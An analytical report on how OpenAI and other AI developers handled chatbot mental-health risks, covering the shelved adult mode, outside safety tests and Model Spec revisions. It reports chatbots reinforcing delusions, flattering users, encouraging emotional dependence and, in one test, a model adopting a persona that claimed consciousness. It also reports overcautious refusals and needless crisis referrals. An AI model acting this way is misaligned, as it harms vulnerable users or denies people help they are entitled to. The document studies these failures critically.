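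OpenAI gave itself 120 days to improve the new safety features, according to *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*, a news report. When it announced GPT-4o's retirement in January 2026, it promised to address "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses". OpenAI thereby admitted that over-caution was a real fault, not just a complaint from users attached to an old model. The announcement did not mention the router or offer a way to opt out of it.

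### Adult mode

In August 2025, Sam Altman said OpenAI had tried to resist products that would increase growth or revenue but conflict with its mission. Asked for an example, he said the company had not put a "sexbot avatar" in ChatGPT, Fortune (2025) reported. Two months later, he announced that OpenAI would relax restrictions for adults and allow erotica for those who had verified their age, starting in December.

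That October, OpenAI also introduced a council of outside advisers to help define healthy interactions with AI for people of all ages (*Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*, 2025). When OpenAI briefed the council on adult mode in January 2026, its members unanimously opposed the plan, arguing that AI-generated erotica could encourage unhealthy emotional dependency and that minors would find a way to access it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, also reports that OpenAI was struggling with errors in its age detection.

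The plan was narrower than the phrase "adult mode" suggests. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* describes a text-only feature. Even so, OpenAI kept postponing it:

- In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" and told teams to concentrate on the core ChatGPT experience until the first quarter of 2026, according to Shrivastava, in *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again*.
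- In early March 2026, OpenAI delayed the launch to work on intelligence, personality and personalisation. Its spokesperson, quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*, said the company still believed in "treating adults like adults".
- On 25 March, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to pressure from all three groups.

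In September 2026, adult mode still had no launch date, and ChatGPT's limits on erotic content still applied, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

It is hard to tell how much the advisers' warning mattered. OpenAI continued with the plan for about two months after they unanimously objected, and by the time it stopped, it had several other reasons. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) describes a broader retreat from consumer products towards business customers, and cites the Financial Times on trouble removing references to incest and bestiality during testing. Thubron, in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*, mentions worried investors and opposition from Ryan Beiermeister, then OpenAI's vice-president for product policy. OpenAI later dismissed her over an allegation of sex discrimination, which she denies. The company says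 her objection to adult mode was not the reason.

A test published by Common Sense Media in October 2026 supports the advisers' point about minors. Researchers using accounts registered to adults told ChatGPT that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but did not move the accounts to its version for teenagers, according to The Indian Express article *ChatGPT for Teens an 'unacceptable risk' to young users*. Adults have complained of being mistaken for minors, so stricter age detection would lock more adults out of adult mode.

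Kirk and colleagues' findings on attachment make the warning about dependency plausible, but the researchers did not study erotica. A nightly romance with a character that remembers the user seems more likely to create attachment than an explicit story, which a person might read as they would a novel. Android Authority reports that OpenAI now says it wants to research explicit conversations and emotional attachment before it decides. It would have been better to start that research before announcing a launch month.

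### Adults' freedom and the users with most to lose

Adults can read erotic fiction, talk to strangers online and spend their evenings alone without justifying themselves to a company. Users who object to the restrictions see turning to a chatbot for pleasure or comfort as the same kind of private choice. In their view, a developer that overrides that choice because the conversation has turned emotional treats sadness or desire as incompetence. Most people who talk to ChatGPT about their feelings show no sign of crisis, but the restrictions affect them as well as the few who do.

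The best reply is that freedom to choose does not oblige a company to sell every product, and that some choices are poorly informed, such as the preference for a sycophantic model that Ibrahim and colleagues found. A person may choose such a model while well and be less able to stop using it once ill. Data could show how often people come to regret their choice, though not how much weight freedom deserves. Six months after users pick a warmer or less restricted setting, OpenAI could ask whether they still endorse the choice, then ask again after they have spent time without that setting.

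Isolated and neurodivergent users have a stronger case against restriction than autonomy alone provides, because they may have no good substitute for a chatbot. Someone who finds talking to people exhausting may rely on one to rehearse a difficult phone call or calm down afterward, and someone without friends can't follow advice to talk to a friend. Trials have found that companion chatbots can relieve loneliness, at least briefly, which makes these users' accounts credible.

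The people with the most to gain may also be the most exposed to harm. A chatbot that helps someone get through a phone call may also make it easier for them to avoid contact with friends. Posts from people who felt helped cannot show which effect is larger for this group. To find out, researchers would have to recruit enough isolated and neurodivergent people, randomly assign them to a warmer or a more cautious model, and follow their daily functioning and human contact for months. The trial would be ethical only if both models had reliable crisis safeguards.

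Users could also help decide what counts as a good reply. OpenAI consulted some users for its 2026 mental-health benchmark, but only about non-acute conversations, so it did not learn how they would want ChatGPT to respond in a crisis.

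## Independent tests of the revised systems

OpenAI's own figures showed large improvements after its October 2025 retraining, but the company wrote both the tests and the standard behind them. Outside researchers have since tested the revised models, and most found that newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic handle delusion and suicidal thoughts much better than GPT-4o did. The results for teenagers are worse, and the size of the improvement depends heavily on the test method.

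### GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and delusion

Two tests from late 2025 seem to contradict each other, although people at King's College London worked on both.

In the first test, a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist played patients in conversations with the free version of ChatGPT-5. King's and the Association of Clinical Psychologists UK ran the test with the Guardian, according to Macao News' *ChatGPT-5 encourages delusions and risky behaviours in some people, study finds* (2025). eWeek's *New Research Warns ChatGPT-5 Still Gives Dangerous Advice to Mentally Ill Users* (2025) reports that when one character claimed to be "the next Einstein", ChatGPT played along and offered to model crypto investments based on his discovery. It also reports that when another said he was invincible and could walk through traffic, ChatGPT congratulated him on his "god-mode energy". OpenAI had promised in August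 to correct ChatGPT's replies to users who feel invincible.

eWeek sets these findings against OpenAI's claim to have cut undesired responses by at least 65%. Both could be true, because a 65% cut leaves about a third of the bad replies and the clinicians were looking for them. But eWeek does not report how many conversations the clinicians held, so the examples can't show how often ChatGPT failed.

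OpenAI did much better in the second test. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2 Instant with GPT-4o and models from three other companies on 16 December 2025, five days after GPT-5.2's release. Most of the researchers worked at the City University of New York.

A researcher first played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. Lee talked to GPT-5.0 Instant in ChatGPT for 116 turns in September 2025, before OpenAI's retraining. By the end, the chatbot was calling itself Anima, claiming to be developing consciousness and helping Lee log evidence for his theory.

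The researchers then gave each of the five models this transcript, as if the model had written Anima's replies, and added one of 16 test messages. In one message, Lee wants to hide his beliefs from his psychiatrist. The researchers repeated 12 of the messages with only the first 50 turns, and again with no history. Coders with psychology training scored 195 replies from 0 to 3 for risk and for safety, without knowing which model had produced them. Risk covers behaviour such as accepting the delusion or adding to it, and safety covers behaviour such as questioning it or directing Lee to other people.

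| Model | Average risk | Average safety | Effect of a longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Less risk, more safety |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | More safety |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | More risk, less safety |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | More risk |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | No significant change |

GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with the full transcript. The same transcript made GPT-5.2 more careful. When Lee asked for a letter telling his family about the simulation, GPT-5.2 declined to present the simulation as literal truth. It offered a letter, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, saying that his thoughts had been frightening and that he could not carry this alone. The article includes no response from the companies.

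The comparison may understate OpenAI's progress because Nicholls and colleagues used the original GPT-4o from May 2024, which was less sycophantic than the versions people were using in the spring of 2025. However, they tested only one fictional user and generated a single reply to almost every message.

The failures the clinicians found are compatible with GPT-5.2's good scores. The clinicians published their results before GPT-5.2 existed, so OpenAI may have fixed some of those failures. They could also adapt each message to the last reply and keep pushing, whereas Lee's messages were fixed. Finally, a model can have a low average score and still give an occasional terrible reply. Each model in the second test had 39 scored replies, and a model that failed badly in 2% of replies would have a 45% chance of showing no such failure in 39.

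### Real conversations and the ChatGPT app

A researcher who knew how the story would develop wrote Lee's messages. *DelusionEval* (2026) instead tested newer models on 589 conversation histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. The models wrote the replies, and researchers measured how often each model showed behaviours linked to delusion.

GPT-5.4 attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas 6.7% of the time, compared with 45.1% for GPT-4o. It dismissed evidence against the user's beliefs 0.2% of the time, down from 5.7%. It still affirmed or praised users 61.7% of the time, down from 88.6%. These results are good evidence of improvement because the messages came from the kind of people the revisions were meant to protect.

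The results for long conversations, however, are the opposite of those of Nicholls and colleagues. GPT-5.4 showed more delusional behaviour when the researchers gave it more of the earlier conversation. Across the models, adding 350 messages before a user's expression of suicidal thoughts raised the rate at which they failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%.

The histories differ as well as the models. By turn 116, Lee believes he is a system administrator who can edit reality, which gives a model that can recognise delusions overwhelming evidence of one. A real person's history may contain weaker clues spread among ordinary requests, so more of it would give the model more of the user's style and assumptions to imitate without making the danger much clearer. A developer that tested only with stories like Lee's could wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem of long conversations.

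Replaying real chats has its own weakness because the user cannot react to the new model. If the new model questions a belief, the user's next message still responds to what the old model wrote. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) describes a test with the same limitation, in which researchers sent 15 models the same 30-message script, with one message for each day of a month. In the script, the fictional user becomes psychotic however well the model replies.

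Even GPT-4o behaved better in the *DelusionEval* replay than in the original transcripts, most of which it had produced. Some of that difference was inevitable because the researchers had chosen conversations that went wrong. But the replay also lacked the system prompt and the memory of other chats that may have been present in the original conversations, so it may underestimate how badly a model behaves in the app.

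Researchers usually test models through the API because they can automate the tests. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares the API with the ordinary chat interface and reports large differences between them. In the chat interface, ChatGPT-5 reinforced delusions about a third as intensely as ChatGPT-4o and escalated them about a sixth as intensely. The improvement was much smaller in open-ended intellectual discussions, where ChatGPT-5 behaved almost like ChatGPT-4o. Allan Brooks's belief in his mathematical formula grew out of that kind of discussion.

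Logs of real users' chats with GPT-5 are still scarce. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses about 391,000 messages from 19 people. GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the chats and GPT-5 for 11.8%. The researchers also found sycophancy and delusions in the GPT-5 chats, but had too few of these chats to compare the models.

### Transluce's 50,000 conversations

Transluce ran a much larger simulation. Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that Transluce tested 77 model versions in more than 50,000 conversations with simulated users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic scanned real chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, which it used to make the simulated users more realistic.

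Transluce measured 14 behaviours and found that recent models were far less likely to encourage suicide or reinforce delusions explicitly. Digital Trends reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was also less likely to encourage unhealthy dependence, but gives no figures. This result is welcome because most outside tests focus on delusion and suicide. However, the test examined what the model writes to a simulated user, so it does not show whether real users become dependent.

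Most models still helped with farewell notes or fiction about suicide when the user's distress should have been apparent. Newer models often did this while also urging the user to seek support. Such a reply passes if graders check only whether it mentions a crisis line but fails if they check whether it supplies harmful material, so two evaluators could publish very different scores for the same model.

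OpenAI told Axios that the report showed encouraging progress and that it had more work under way. Anthropic and Google also described their safeguards and promised to improve them. None of the three disputed the findings, perhaps because all three had worked with Transluce. The lab plans to release its evaluation tools by the end of 2026, which would let researchers who have not worked with it repeat the tests.

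### Comparing developers

No developer's models did best in every test. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did about equally well with Lee. In *DelusionEval*, Claude Opus 4.7 attributed grand significance to users 22.3% of the time, more than three times as often as GPT-5.4 but half as often as GPT-4o.

Gemini's results vary even more. Rosebud, which makes a journaling app, tested 41 models on five scenarios, ten times each. In the hardest, the user mentions losing a job and then asks a factual question that hints at suicidal intent. Gemini 3 Pro was one of three models that recognised the danger every time, according to Rosebud's *Introducing CARE*. Yet Nicholls and colleagues placed the same model in their high-risk group. The tests measure different abilities. Rosebud's scenario requires a model to notice one clue in one message, while Lee's requires it to abandon a story that it appears to have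 been telling for 116 turns. A developer that advertised only Rosebud's result would be telling the truth, but could mislead customers who need to know how the model behaves in long conversations.

*New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* (Becker's Behavioral Health) summarises a broader comparison published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. The researchers tested nine chatbots in 810 simulated conversations, using 30 user profiles. They found that risk usually built up over several turns and that newer models generally did better. Some of the researchers worked at Microsoft AI, so the study is independent of OpenAI but not of the AI industry. Three conversations per profile with each chatbot are too few to rank the chatbots for a particular kind of user.

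Evidence on companion apps is older. In April 2025, Common Sense Media and Stanford researchers reported that Character.AI, Replika and Nomi easily produced sexual content and dangerous advice in tests (Duffy, 2025, *Kids and teens under 18 shouldn’t use AI companion apps*). Replika and Nomi replied that their services were for adults only, and Character.AI pointed to its recent safety measures for young people. The tests came before Character.AI banned open-ended chat for minors, so they provide a baseline for measuring the later changes.

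Common Sense Media also tested general assistants for use by teenagers, and in November 2025 it rated ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI an unacceptable risk for mental-health support. Its *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) reports that they had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm but consistently missed other conditions. In January 2026, Common Sense Media judged xAI's Grok unsafe for teenagers too, partly because Grok was poor at identifying users under 18.

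### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. It is a set of settings, instructions, classifiers and interface features that ChatGPT turns on when it identifies a user as 13 to 17. OpenAI promised stronger protections, a study mode that parents could schedule, alerts to parents about eating disorders, and a chatbot that would act less like a "friend".

Child-safety experts doubted at the time that ChatGPT for Teens would adequately protect young people, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. In *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens*, Common Sense Media supported the idea of a separate experience for minors but warned that parental controls do not help most families, because parents do not understand them or do not turn them on.

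The group was well placed to measure the effect of the launch, because it had just tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts in July and early August. It ran the same prompts again between 25 August and 28 September, bringing the total to more than 4,000. In early October it rated the product an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) identifies five main failures:

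- Parents received no alerts from more than a dozen new linked accounts, although testers wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour.
- ChatGPT gave no crisis resource in 26% of the replies that needed one.
- It still talked like a friend. When a tester said that friends thought they talked to it too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me."
- Teenagers could skip the tutoring in study mode by choosing "Show me the answer".
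- Age prediction never moved accounts registered to 19-year-olds to the teenage version, although testers posed as young teenagers in about 1,000 prompts over seven days.

OpenAI objected mainly to the first finding. After reading a draft, it told Common Sense that parents receive no alerts until the accounts have been linked for about three hours, a condition it then added to its help pages. In its statement to Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026), it argued that tests completed within that period could not establish whether alerts work as designed. Common Sense checked its records and found that some of the test accounts had been linked for longer than three hours.

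The report does not give that number, but even a small one could be informative. If six accounts had been linked long enough and none produced an alert, the true chance of an alert in such a conversation would probably be below 40%. A three-hour delay is also a serious limitation, since a parent may link accounts because they are worried about their child that evening.

Common Sense did receive four alerts, all from accounts that testers had used for weeks. It infers that alerts depend more on an account's history than on a message's severity. Four alerts are too few to establish this, and the older accounts may also have been linked for longer, which would fit OpenAI's explanation equally well. The two alerts before the launch took three hours and three days to arrive, and the two after it arrived within an hour.

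OpenAI's objection does not affect the results on crisis replies, which do not depend on linked accounts. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. The table shows how ChatGPT answered those 201.

| The reply... | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
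| Gave any of these or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Ended with a question | 28% | 2% |

Hotline referrals fell by about 20 replies, which is probably too large a drop to be due to chance. The fall from 77% to 74% is only about six replies and could easily be due to chance. More replies mentioned a trusted adult, which is an improvement.

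The loss of clarifying questions may matter most. Before the launch, ChatGPT often asked whether the user felt faint or had taken something. Without those questions, its replies rest on a guess about how urgent the situation is. OpenAI's researchers had found that models struggled to ask for context and to judge urgency.

Common Sense acknowledges that it can't separate the effects of the new teen settings from those of changes to the underlying model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) announced new default models on 6 August, during the earlier round of tests. OpenAI's simulations had already shown the updated GPT-5.6 Sol doing worse on self-harm than the previous default. Some of the decline may therefore come from the model rather than ChatGPT for Teens, and OpenAI needs to know the cause to decide what to repair.

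The report also credits ChatGPT with refusing every request for romantic or sexual roleplay, and clinicians judged much of its advice sound. In a conversation about an eating disorder, it declined to set a minimum calorie number, recognised signs of physical danger and repeatedly told the user to involve her mother and a doctor. Engadget notes that the OpenAI Foundation partly funds the institute that ran the tests, which makes it less likely that hostility to the company explains the verdict.

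OpenAI introduced break reminders in 2025, but testers saw only two in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions spread over several chats, so a teenager can apparently avoid the reminders by opening a new chat. When a tester described four days without sleep and hearing voices, ChatGPT interrupted to ask which of two replies they preferred. OpenAI had partly blamed user ratings for the April 2025 failure, and the preferences of someone in that state are a particularly poor guide for a model.

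### Disagreement over good replies

Common Sense counts a missing hotline as a failure when its psychiatrists thought one was needed, but it also criticises unnecessary referrals. ChatGPT gave a crisis resource for 27 of 30 ADHD prompts that did not call for one. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered High-Risk Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds* reports that researchers also faulted ChatGPT for avoiding direct answers to low-risk questions, such as where someone with suicidal thoughts can find help online.

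Ending a conversation is harder to score. In the 30-day test, Claude Opus 4.1 closed the chat instead of answering the last message. One grader might approve because the model stopped reinforcing a delusion, while another might object that it left a psychotic person alone. OpenAI's Model Spec supports the second view, since it instructs the model never to quit a conversation about mental health. Evaluators who publish their scoring rules and full transcripts, as Nicholls and colleagues did, at least let readers apply their own standard.

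### Users' health after the changes

None of these tests tracks whether fewer users became deluded, dependent or suicidal after a company changed its model. If GPT-5.2 gently questions a person's delusion, that person may call a friend, as the researchers hope, or may switch to Grok and find agreement there, and the GPT-5.2 transcript would look the same in either case.

Outside researchers cannot recruit nearly enough people to measure rare harm. Suppose chatbot use contributes to one psychiatric admission a year for every 100,000 users, and a revision halves that rate. Even if researchers could identify those admissions perfectly, they would need about 4.7 million people using each version for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

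OpenAI has enough users for such a comparison. It already releases some changes gradually, as it did with ChatGPT for Teens, so it could choose at random who receives a change first. But hospitals hold the records of who became ill, and linking those records to chat accounts would require users' consent and much stronger privacy protection than an ordinary product test does.

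## What changed in the published rules, and how long it took

OpenAI's published rules are dated, so outsiders can trace what the company asked of its models and when, though nobody has measured whether the changes left users healthier. Its most important revision for distressed users appeared on 27 October 2025, six months after it withdrew a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. The revision added rules on delusion, mania and users' relationships with other people, none of which were in the company's mental-health guidance that spring.

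### The Model Spec of October 2025

| Subject | Early 2025 | 27 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | Platform level: do not encourage or enable it | Root level: also respond to indirect signs of risk |
| Delusion and mania | No rule | Root level: do not encourage either |
| Relationships with other people | No section | Root level: do not undermine them |
| How to talk about mental health | User level | User level, with the same wording |

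The move from platform to root was partly a change of name. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company renamed its top level in September 2025 and placed it above the system level, which had previously had equal authority. Root rules therefore override even OpenAI's own standing instructions to a model. If OpenAI releases its postponed adult mode, it would have to rewrite the Model Spec to switch off the rule on relationships, because a system prompt could not override it.

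The root level matters more for companion apps because, under the October text, a company that builds one on OpenAI's models cannot tell a character to confirm a user's delusions or turn the user against their friends.

### Newscasters, Iceland and indirect signs of risk

In its rules on delusion, OpenAI tells the model to affirm users' feelings without affirming or escalating ungrounded beliefs that might distress them. Two of its examples involve a user who thinks television newscasters can read their thoughts.

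When the user seems calm, the approved reply shows interest, suggests that the link may be a coincidence, and asks whether the newscasters have ever failed to mention what the user was thinking. When the user is stressed and asks why the newscasters might be targeting them, the approved reply says the experience may be a symptom of stress, suggests talking to a clinician or someone they trust, and gives crisis resources. OpenAI marks the inquisitive reply as flawed in this case because it ignores the user's distress.

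The reply to the calm user can be criticised for not suggesting that they seek help, since a belief in mind-reading newscasters can be a sign of psychosis even when it doesn't frighten the person. The user could also take the statement that they seem to have noticed "a strong link" as agreement. In the reply's defence, contradicting the belief outright might end the conversation, and therapists also ask people to look for evidence against a belief.

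OpenAI published a firmer example the same day. In its post on the clinicians' work, the retrained model tells a frightened user that no aircraft or outside force can steal their thoughts. In the Model Spec, the model tells the stressed television viewer only that it can't say why the newscasters would single them out, which leaves open the possibility that they do. The two examples don't make clear whether OpenAI wants the model to contradict a delusion or just to avoid confirming it.

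In the clearer example, on mania, a user who feels incredible after two nights without sleep asks for cheap flights to Iceland the next day, to see the Northern Lights and "connect the final dots". In the approved reply, the chatbot points out that the user hasn't slept and may be deciding impulsively, recommends rest, and encourages them to talk to a professional or a loved one. It does not search for flights. OpenAI's example of a violation is a reply that shares the user's excitement and lists flights.

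This restricts an adult who wants to buy a plane ticket, even if they insist that they feel fine. But a healthy person loses little, since they can quickly find the flight elsewhere, while someone who is manic may avoid an expensive and dangerous trip. Cases with fewer signs of mania are harder, such as a student who is cheerful after one sleepless night and wants to book a holiday. OpenAI gives no example of where caution should stop.

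OpenAI also extended the self-harm rule to users who state no intention of hurting themselves, if the context strongly suggests a credible risk. In its example, a user who has lost their job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy an ordinary item that is worrying in that context. A reply that sympathises and then names some shops violates the rule. Most models could not yet meet this requirement reliably, as Rosebud's hardest test scenario showed.

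### Relationships with other people

The new section "Respect real-world ties" bars the model from any relationship with a user that undermines their capacity or desire for human company. This rule applies even if the user sees the model as a companion.

OpenAI's examples show what this means in a single reply:

- A user with romantic feelings for the model asks whether that is okay. The model says it is, provided the feelings don't harm their relationships or make them withdraw from what matters to them. It does not claim to return them.
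- A user wants to stop talking to all their friends. The model sympathises but warns that this could leave them lonelier.
- A user asks whether to break up with someone. The model helps them think and leaves the decision to them.
- A user feels lonely tonight. The model offers to talk, without declaring affection or wishing it could hold them.

These are sensible replies, and the last shows that OpenAI does not expect the model to send people to their friends every time they want company. The answer about romantic feelings is also right to treat them as a problem only when they harm the rest of the person's life. But it leaves the user to judge whether that has happened, and someone who has already withdrawn from everyone may be slow to notice.

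The rule is much harder to check than its examples because it concerns the user's life outside the transcript. Developers will probably train and test for the wording of replies, which would miss relationships that harm the user even though no individual message is bad.

OpenAI also barred the model from "proactively" flirting or escalating emotional closeness, which leaves some room for both when the user starts it. That keeps ordinary romantic fiction possible, but a lonely user can still steer the model towards the attachment the section is meant to prevent.

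### What the October revision left alone

Sycophancy caused the April 2025 scandal, but in March 2026 OpenAI still listed avoiding it among its defaults, which users or application developers can override. This is defensible because a user may want uncritical encouragement before a job interview. Even if the default is overridden, the new root-level rule would apply when flattery feeds a delusion, but not when a chatbot keeps telling someone that a weak business plan is brilliant.

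OpenAI had addressed one motive for flattery a few weeks earlier, when its September revision added a section called "No other objectives". The section commits OpenAI to optimising replies for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. The following month, ChatGPT staff were working towards a goal of 5% more daily users. That goal did not necessarily breach the commitment, but outsiders could not check whether it did without OpenAI's training data and internal targets.

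Some changes that affect engagement did not require a new rule. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to use fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…", which invite the user to send another message. OpenAI described this in its release notes as an improvement in tone, but it also removes a small incentive to keep chatting.

Long conversations received the least attention. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows, but every example in the new passages on delusion, mania and relationships is one message followed by one reply. Under the closest rule, a general one in the chain of command, the model must not let lower-level content, including its own earlier messages, change how it interprets higher-level rules. A model that has encouraged a theory for 300 messages should therefore not treat its own encouragement as a reason to continue.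 The rule states the aim well, but OpenAI gives no example of how a model should retract what it has said or explain the reversal to a user who has come to trust it.

### The Under-18 Principles

On 18 December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17. They supplement the general rules, which still apply to teenagers. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments:

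- put teenagers' safety first, even when it conflicts with other goals;
- encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help;
- treat teenagers as teenagers, neither talking down to them nor treating them as adults;
- be transparent by setting clear expectations.

The first commitment settles a conflict that the rules for adults leave to case-by-case judgment. If an adult asks ChatGPT to keep a dangerous diet private, OpenAI might respect that choice. The model must refuse to help a teenager conceal harm, and should encourage them to involve a parent or another trusted adult. It must also refuse sexualised or violent immersive roleplay with teenagers.

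Before publishing the principles, OpenAI showed them to outside experts, including the American Psychological Association, which reviewed an early draft. The association's chief executive, Arthur Evans, called for developers to be more protective of younger users and for adults to supervise young people's use closely.

In the same post, OpenAI said that when it was unsure of someone's age, it would default to the version for under-18s. The written rules therefore apply more widely than the parental controls, since no parent has to act. But the rules depend on age prediction, which failed in Common Sense Media's later tests.

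OpenAI tightened the principles on 18 August 2026, when it launched ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the model should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. An OpenAI representative quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* also said the model should not call itself a friend.

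The new limits cover affectionate language that is otherwise harmless, as well as sexual roleplay. They are consistent with Kirk and colleagues' finding that human-like behaviour increases attachment, although that experiment involved only adults.

The written rule changed on launch day, but the model's behavior did not fully change to match it. In Common Sense Media's tests over the following weeks, ChatGPT still talked like a friend.

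### The rewrite of October 2026

OpenAI reorganised the whole Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. The Spec is now based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

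Two of the changes relate to flattery. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that users and developers can still explicitly ask the model to adopt a point of view, but the model should not infer that preference from a guess about what the person wants to hear. The other change is a new section on memory, which OpenAI had found in 2025 sometimes made GPT-4o more sycophantic. Under this section, the model should use memory and personalisation in proportion to the task and respect the user's privacy and control. In OpenAI's example, a model that helps someone compare job offers may use priorities they mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes those assumptions visible and lets the person correct them.

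Suppose a user told a chatbot in March that their sister was spying on them. If the chatbot relies on this in June without saying so, it treats a suspicion as a fact. Stating the assumption gives the user a chance to withdraw it, though a user who still believes it would confirm it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found them similar in philosophy and practice. If he is right, the rewrite probably preserved the substance of the 2025 mental-health rules. His main criticism is that in many of the new examples, several considerations already point to the same answer, so they give little guidance on difficult cases. Rules about distressed users need examples for those difficult cases. Almost everyone agrees that a model should not encourage a delusion, but clinicians disagree about how firmly it should contradict one.

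### Anthropic's constitution and Meta's internal rules

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. It relies less on ranked rules than OpenAI's Model Spec does and more on explaining reasons, which Claude is supposed to apply with judgement. Anthropic judges reliance by whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for working code may not want to learn how to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve would not want Claude to do everything for them. Claude may give emotional support to people who rely on it, while showing that it cares about their having other good sources of support.

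Anthropic's test suits people whom a general rule fits badly. An autistic adult who rehearses phone calls with Claude every day might endorse that reliance after careful thought, which would make it acceptable under the test. But a transcript doesn't show whether a user has reflected, and a person in the middle of an attachment may sincerely endorse it and regret it a year later. OpenAI aims for rules that let readers agree on whether a given reply complies. This makes breaches easier to identify, but it also treats some healthy users as if they were at risk.

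Anthropic also acted before it published the constitution, adding its crisis banner and system-prompt guidance by the end of 2025.

In August 2025, Reuters revealed that an internal Meta document had allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them.

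The rule would have drawn objections at once if Meta had published it, but the company kept its standards internal. Parents could not object before the leak, and afterwards they had only Meta's account of what it had deleted. Meta's most visible later change was to its product, when it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026. The public also learned of Character.AI's changes mostly through announcements about features and age limits. For both companies, outsiders can date changes to the products more easily than changes to the rules for what the models should say.

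### How long each change took

For ChatGPT, the record is complete enough to compare five issues.

| Issue | First public evidence | Company acknowledgement | Product change | Written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Late April 2025: users' screenshots | 27 April 2025 | 27–28 April 2025: new system prompt, then rollback | By 12 February 2025 |
| Emotional reliance | 25 March 2025: OpenAI–MIT trial | 2 May 2025 | 4 August 2025: break reminders; 3 October 2025: retrained model | 27 October 2025 |
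| Delusion | From April 2025: press reports | 4 August 2025 | 3 October 2025: retrained model | 27 October 2025 |
| Long conversations | April–June 2025: press reports of gradual fixation | 26 August 2025 | 3 October 2025: retrained model; May 2026: safety summaries | No dedicated rule in the October 2025 revision |
| Minors | 26 August 2025: *Raine* lawsuit | 26 August 2025 | Late September 2025: parental controls | 18 December 2025 |

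The dates of first evidence are the least certain. Researchers had described sycophancy years before the April screenshots, and in October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over her son's death. OpenAI took about 14 months to write rules for teenagers if her lawsuit counts as a warning to every developer, or 114 days from the Raines' lawsuit if only evidence about ChatGPT counts.

OpenAI published its rules on delusion and emotional reliance on 27 October 2025, but the length of the delay also depends on when one starts counting.

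| Starting point | Date in 2025 | Days until the October text |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the OpenAI–MIT paper | 25 March | 216 |
| Start of the GPT-4o rollback | 28 April | 182 |
| OpenAI admits that GPT-4o missed delusion and dependency | 4 August | 84 |
| *Raine* lawsuit and OpenAI's post on long conversations | 26 August | 62 |
| Release of the retrained model | 3 October | 24 |

The longest figure is nine times the shortest, because each measures a different delay. Counting from the March paper shows how long OpenAI had research on reliance before it wrote a rule, although that research contained little about delusion. The count from 4 August shows how long the company took to publish a rule after admitting the problem. The 24 days since the retrained model measure only how long OpenAI took to publish a rule for something its model was already supposed to do, so they provide almost no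 information about how quickly it responded to evidence.

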